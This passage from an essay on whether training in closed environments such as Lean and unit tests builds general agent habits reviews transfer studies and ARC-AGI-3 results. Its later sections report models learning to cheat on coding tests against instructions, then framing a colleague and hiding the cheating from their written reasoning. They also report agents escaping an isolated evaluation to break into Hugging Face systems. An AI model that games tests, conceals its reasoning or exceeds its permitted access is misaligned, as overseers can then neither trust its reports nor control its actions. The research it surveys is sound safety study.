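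However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises only for the next step can be optimal at every goal its first action must achieve immediately, while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Single-answer training is a one-step task of this kind because the episode ends after one action. The same is true of the unit-test loop for an ideal policy.

The main theorem requires, besides the agent's competence, several assumptions about the environment and the goals. Neither Lean nor the unit-test loop satisfies all of them.

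| Assumption | Lean, tactic by tactic | Unit-test loop |
|---|---|---|
| There are finitely many states | Only because of limits on memory and length | Only because of limits on length |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | No, unless it can also restore states and open other theorems | No, because the conversation only grows |
| The transition rules stay the same | Yes in a fixed version, apart from time limits | Yes, apart from time limits |
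| The agent sees the whole state | Nearly, since the tactic state lists all goals and hypotheses | No, because the private tests stay hidden |
| The agent can pursue many goals in sequence | No, a prover has the single goal of finishing the proof | No, the only goal is to pass the tests |

The last row matters most. Each theorem gives a prover a different starting point, but the goal is always to finish the proof. Nobody gives it other tactic states to reach, so it can ignore any tactic that never helps to finish a proof, and its behaviour need not reveal what such a tactic does.

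The theorem also requires much more competence from the agent when the environment is deterministic. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so in such an environment the agent either always achieves a given goal or never does. If it fails at even one achievable goal, its failure rate δ is 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit on the error. This applies to every real prover, because each one misses at least one provable statement.

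That doesn't prove that provers lack a model of Lean. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a version of the researchers' procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. So the conclusion can hold even when the assumptions don't, but someone would have to check whether it holds for Lean.

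Even if the theorem applied to AlphaProof, it wouldn't show that the model of Lean was in the network. AlphaProof runs Lean during its search, so the agent as a whole contains a perfect transition function, and the network could do well with only a rough model of what tactics do. The theorem would be more informative about a network that wrote tactics without being able to try them first.

A general-purpose agent working in a software repository comes closer to meeting the assumptions. Users give it many different goals, often with several steps, and it can usually undo its changes to files. It doesn't see everything that affects its commands, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments. The paper also proves that even agents competent at a narrower range of goals contain enough information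 to reconstruct a model of their environment.

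## Whether these habits carry over to open environments

A prover that knows exactly how Lean behaves can't do much harm with that knowledge alone. Its training is more relevant to risk if it teaches habits that work elsewhere, such as trying something to see what happens, changing course after an error message and persisting after a failure. A closed environment could then help produce a capable agent even though it contains nothing valuable to damage. If the habits don't carry over, the case for ranking mathematical training as less dangerous than training on real-world tasks is stronger.

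A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same theorems with the same computing time. One copy would write whole proofs and receive only a score, while the other would read Lean's response after every tactic. Researchers would then compare the copies in an unfamiliar interactive environment, such as a website. The same design would work for unit tests. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include parts of this comparison, but none isolates the effect of responses from Lean or a test suite.

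### From mathematics to other questions

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematical problems. One copy learned through single-answer reinforcement learning with GRPO, and another learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model that reasoned at length. The table gives some of the copies' scores, in percent.

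| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation made the model worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. The programming result is the most relevant here because the model got better at writing programs through reinforcement learning without running any during this training. So if a model trained with Lean or an interpreter improves at other tasks, some of the gain may not come from acting on a world.

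Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index, the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning model, the index on four other reasoning tests (GPQA, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA) is about 80%, but most of that comes from ACPBench, where the model's score rose to six times its starting value. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of only about 15%. The starting score on ACPBench, 10.7%, is so low that the original model may often have failed to answer in the required format, in which case some of the gain came from learning the format.

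Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal activations and choice of words less than imitation did. On mathematical problems, the words that reinforcement learning affected most included "But" and "So", which connect steps of an argument. This fits the earlier suggestion that single-answer training mostly selects among habits the model already has.

None of these tests requires the model to act. In ACPBench, the model answers questions about plans but never carries one out, so it never encounters a failed step.

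### Taking an interpreter to other subjects

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematical problems with a Python interpreter. They then tested the models, still with the interpreter, on three collections of questions, mostly about science and other academic subjects. The table gives the average scores.

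| Model | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no interpreter | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| Original model, with interpreter | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| After training with the interpreter | 53.2% | 62.0% |

Before training, access to the interpreter made both models worse. After training on mathematics alone, they did better with the interpreter than the original models did without it, so they probably learned something about using an interpreter that also helped in other subjects. During training, one model's average number of turns per problem rose from 1.6 to about 4, and it went from following the required format 30% of the time to nearly always.

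The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading the interpreter's output. Measuring this would require a third model trained on the same problems without an interpreter, and Huan and colleagues' results suggest that such a model could also improve at science. Chen and colleagues also gave a separate reward for correctly formatted tool calls, which a model can earn without learning anything from the output. Moving to a new subject such as chemistry also didn't require the model to learn how an unfamiliar system responds, because it still used the same Python interpreter.

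### Between interactive environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can move between environments that respond in different ways. They trained each model in one of five environments and tested it in the other four. The environments were WebShop, a shopping site; SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a game about making items; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, for a model with 7 billion weights.

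| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights, gained about 51 points where it trained and 3.3 elsewhere. Skills carried over much better within a single environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

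The individual results behind the averages vary widely. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, probably because both environments reward good search terms and careful reading of long results. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the model came to depend on the list.

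A prover could come to depend on Lean's detailed messages in the same way. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens," and Xi and colleagues partly blame this for the difficulty that models trained in other environments had there. A model that learned to repair mistakes using Lean's messages might be unable to do so when the reply doesn't identify the error.

Xi and colleagues' example of a failed search shows that persistence can carry over without the ability to learn from failure. A model trained on SearchQA responded to poor results by making its next query more specific, while a model trained on ALFWorld kept sending nearly identical queries and getting the same results. Overconfidence was also common after training. In every setting, more than 10% of the errors involved what Xi and colleagues call confirmation bias, where the agent didn't check its conclusions against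 the environment's feedback.

None of the five environments involves proofs or unit tests. Sokoban may be the closest substitute in these studies, since it shares Lean's determinism and risk of dead ends. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared four training environments, including Sokoban and ALFWorld. One of the test environments was SciWorld, a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble ALFWorld's. Agents trained on Sokoban still did better there than agents trained on ALFWorld.

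Liu and colleagues conclude that a training environment's realism matters less than how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the tasks require. To test the effect of more information, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, and results in other environments improved. Lean might be a good training environment by these standards, since a tactic state can contain many hypotheses and a proof can need many steps. But this is an extrapolation from four environments, and they did not test Lean. The improvement may also be only a smaller decline, since scores in unseen environments fell as training continued in their preliminary experiments.

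There is less evidence on whether training over several turns builds more general habits than training over a single turn. Gehring and colleagues compared the two directly, and their trained models improved on other coding benchmarks, but tests can judge the programs there too. Wang and colleagues trained small models on several simple environments and compared versions that wrote out their reasoning with versions that didn't. On the one-turn bandit task, the version with reasoning did better when they reversed which choices were risky (67.6% against 56.3%). On Sokoban, a puzzle that takes several turns, it did worse when they changed the symbols (18.8% against 26.2%). The reasoning on Sokoban also shrank during training, from about 307 tokens to 90.

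Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final result can't distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error over several turns. Their comparison changes the task along with the number of turns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The comparison also conflicts somewhat with Liu and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning helped preserve performance in unseen environments.

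A habit could be useful in many environments even if models don't transfer it by themselves. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) had models write a short strategy before each action and, after a failure, criticize the strategy and propose a different one. This improved training on programming with unit tests, operating an Android phone, calling software tools and rearranging objects in a simulated home. In the programming environment, the original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with strategies, it solved 73% with a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best other method.

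Failed tests and failed taps on a phone screen seem to call for a similar response. But Szot and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment, so their results don't show that a model that learned this response from unit tests would use it on a phone.

### When a model learns to cheat

A coding environment can also teach bad habits, such as looking for loopholes when the model can access the tests. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

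Outsiders can't check this result directly, because Anthropic has not released the environments or the weights of its Claude models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce it with publicly available models. The study trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, on contest problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them.

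Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six tests of misconduct outside the coding problems. To separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of training on code, they compared these models with others trained by the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

With the loopholes in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, despite the instruction not to. With the documents alone, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. In those models' four training runs, the average rate of misconduct across the six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One test, in which the model can frame a colleague, had rates from 15% to 65% and accounted for much of the average, including more than four fifths of it in the worst run.

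The wider misconduct appeared less consistently than the cheating. The Olmo model with 32 billion weights clearly misbehaved more often than the comparison model trained with the loopholes closed. The difference was less certain for the 7-billion-weight model, partly because its comparison model also became slightly worse during training. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to cheat, but the largest one behaved better on the misconduct tests than it had originally.

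In two of the four models, including the larger Olmo model, some of the later misconduct may come from training on the documents about cheating rather than from the models' own cheating. Both behaved worse after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. According to Golechha and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such effect in their model.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a narrower effect from reinforcement learning without such documents. The model learned to cheat in particular contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. The habit of cheating still carried over, and a model that looks for easy ways to earn a reward in a new environment could cause harm even without broader misalignment.

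Gehring and colleagues also used one possible safeguard, a penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. In the larger Olmo model, Golechha and colleagues observed less misconduct with a strong penalty than with none. But the model's written reasoning also omitted the cheating more often, which would make it harder for a reader to notice. Golechha and colleagues suggest the two effects may be connected.

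### An outside check with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation that measures how well AI systems acquire new skills. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to act to discover the rules and the goal. They are closed in two of the three senses, because they are deterministic and isolated, but the agent does not know their rules. People can solve all of the games.

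When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best verified score for a leading model was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are for the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses. A second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. The table shows how much the harness changes Astra's score at three levels of reasoning effort.

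| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These are strong results for an agent that has to learn by acting. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on the rules it discovered, written in a shorthand of its own. When ARC Prize also let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote a route finder, added the rules for combat and patrols as it discovered them, and used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

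A person with long practice in programming might approach an unfamiliar game this way, so training with code execution may explain the behavior, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. The improvement over the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was large, since that model scored 7.8% on the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the new model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. If all three changed between the models, the scores alone don't let us tell which was responsible. Researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one kind of training, and laboratories don't disclose enough about their training mix for outsiders to do this.

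The harness can also change a score without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol's score to preserving the model's reasoning and compressing its conversations. A model may therefore score low because it kept losing track of what it had learned, even if it can learn by acting.

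The result makes it hard to argue that language models can't learn to work out the rules of an unfamiliar system by acting on it, since OpenAI's training mix, whatever it was, produced a model that can. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

### When a closed environment is not closed

A code execution environment is closed only if the people who set it up keep it isolated. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation in July and broken into real systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

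Persistence is harmless in Lean because the model can only try another tactic. On a computer with a route to the internet, it may lead a model to try systems that nobody authorized it to touch. OpenAI has since used the incident to design a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.
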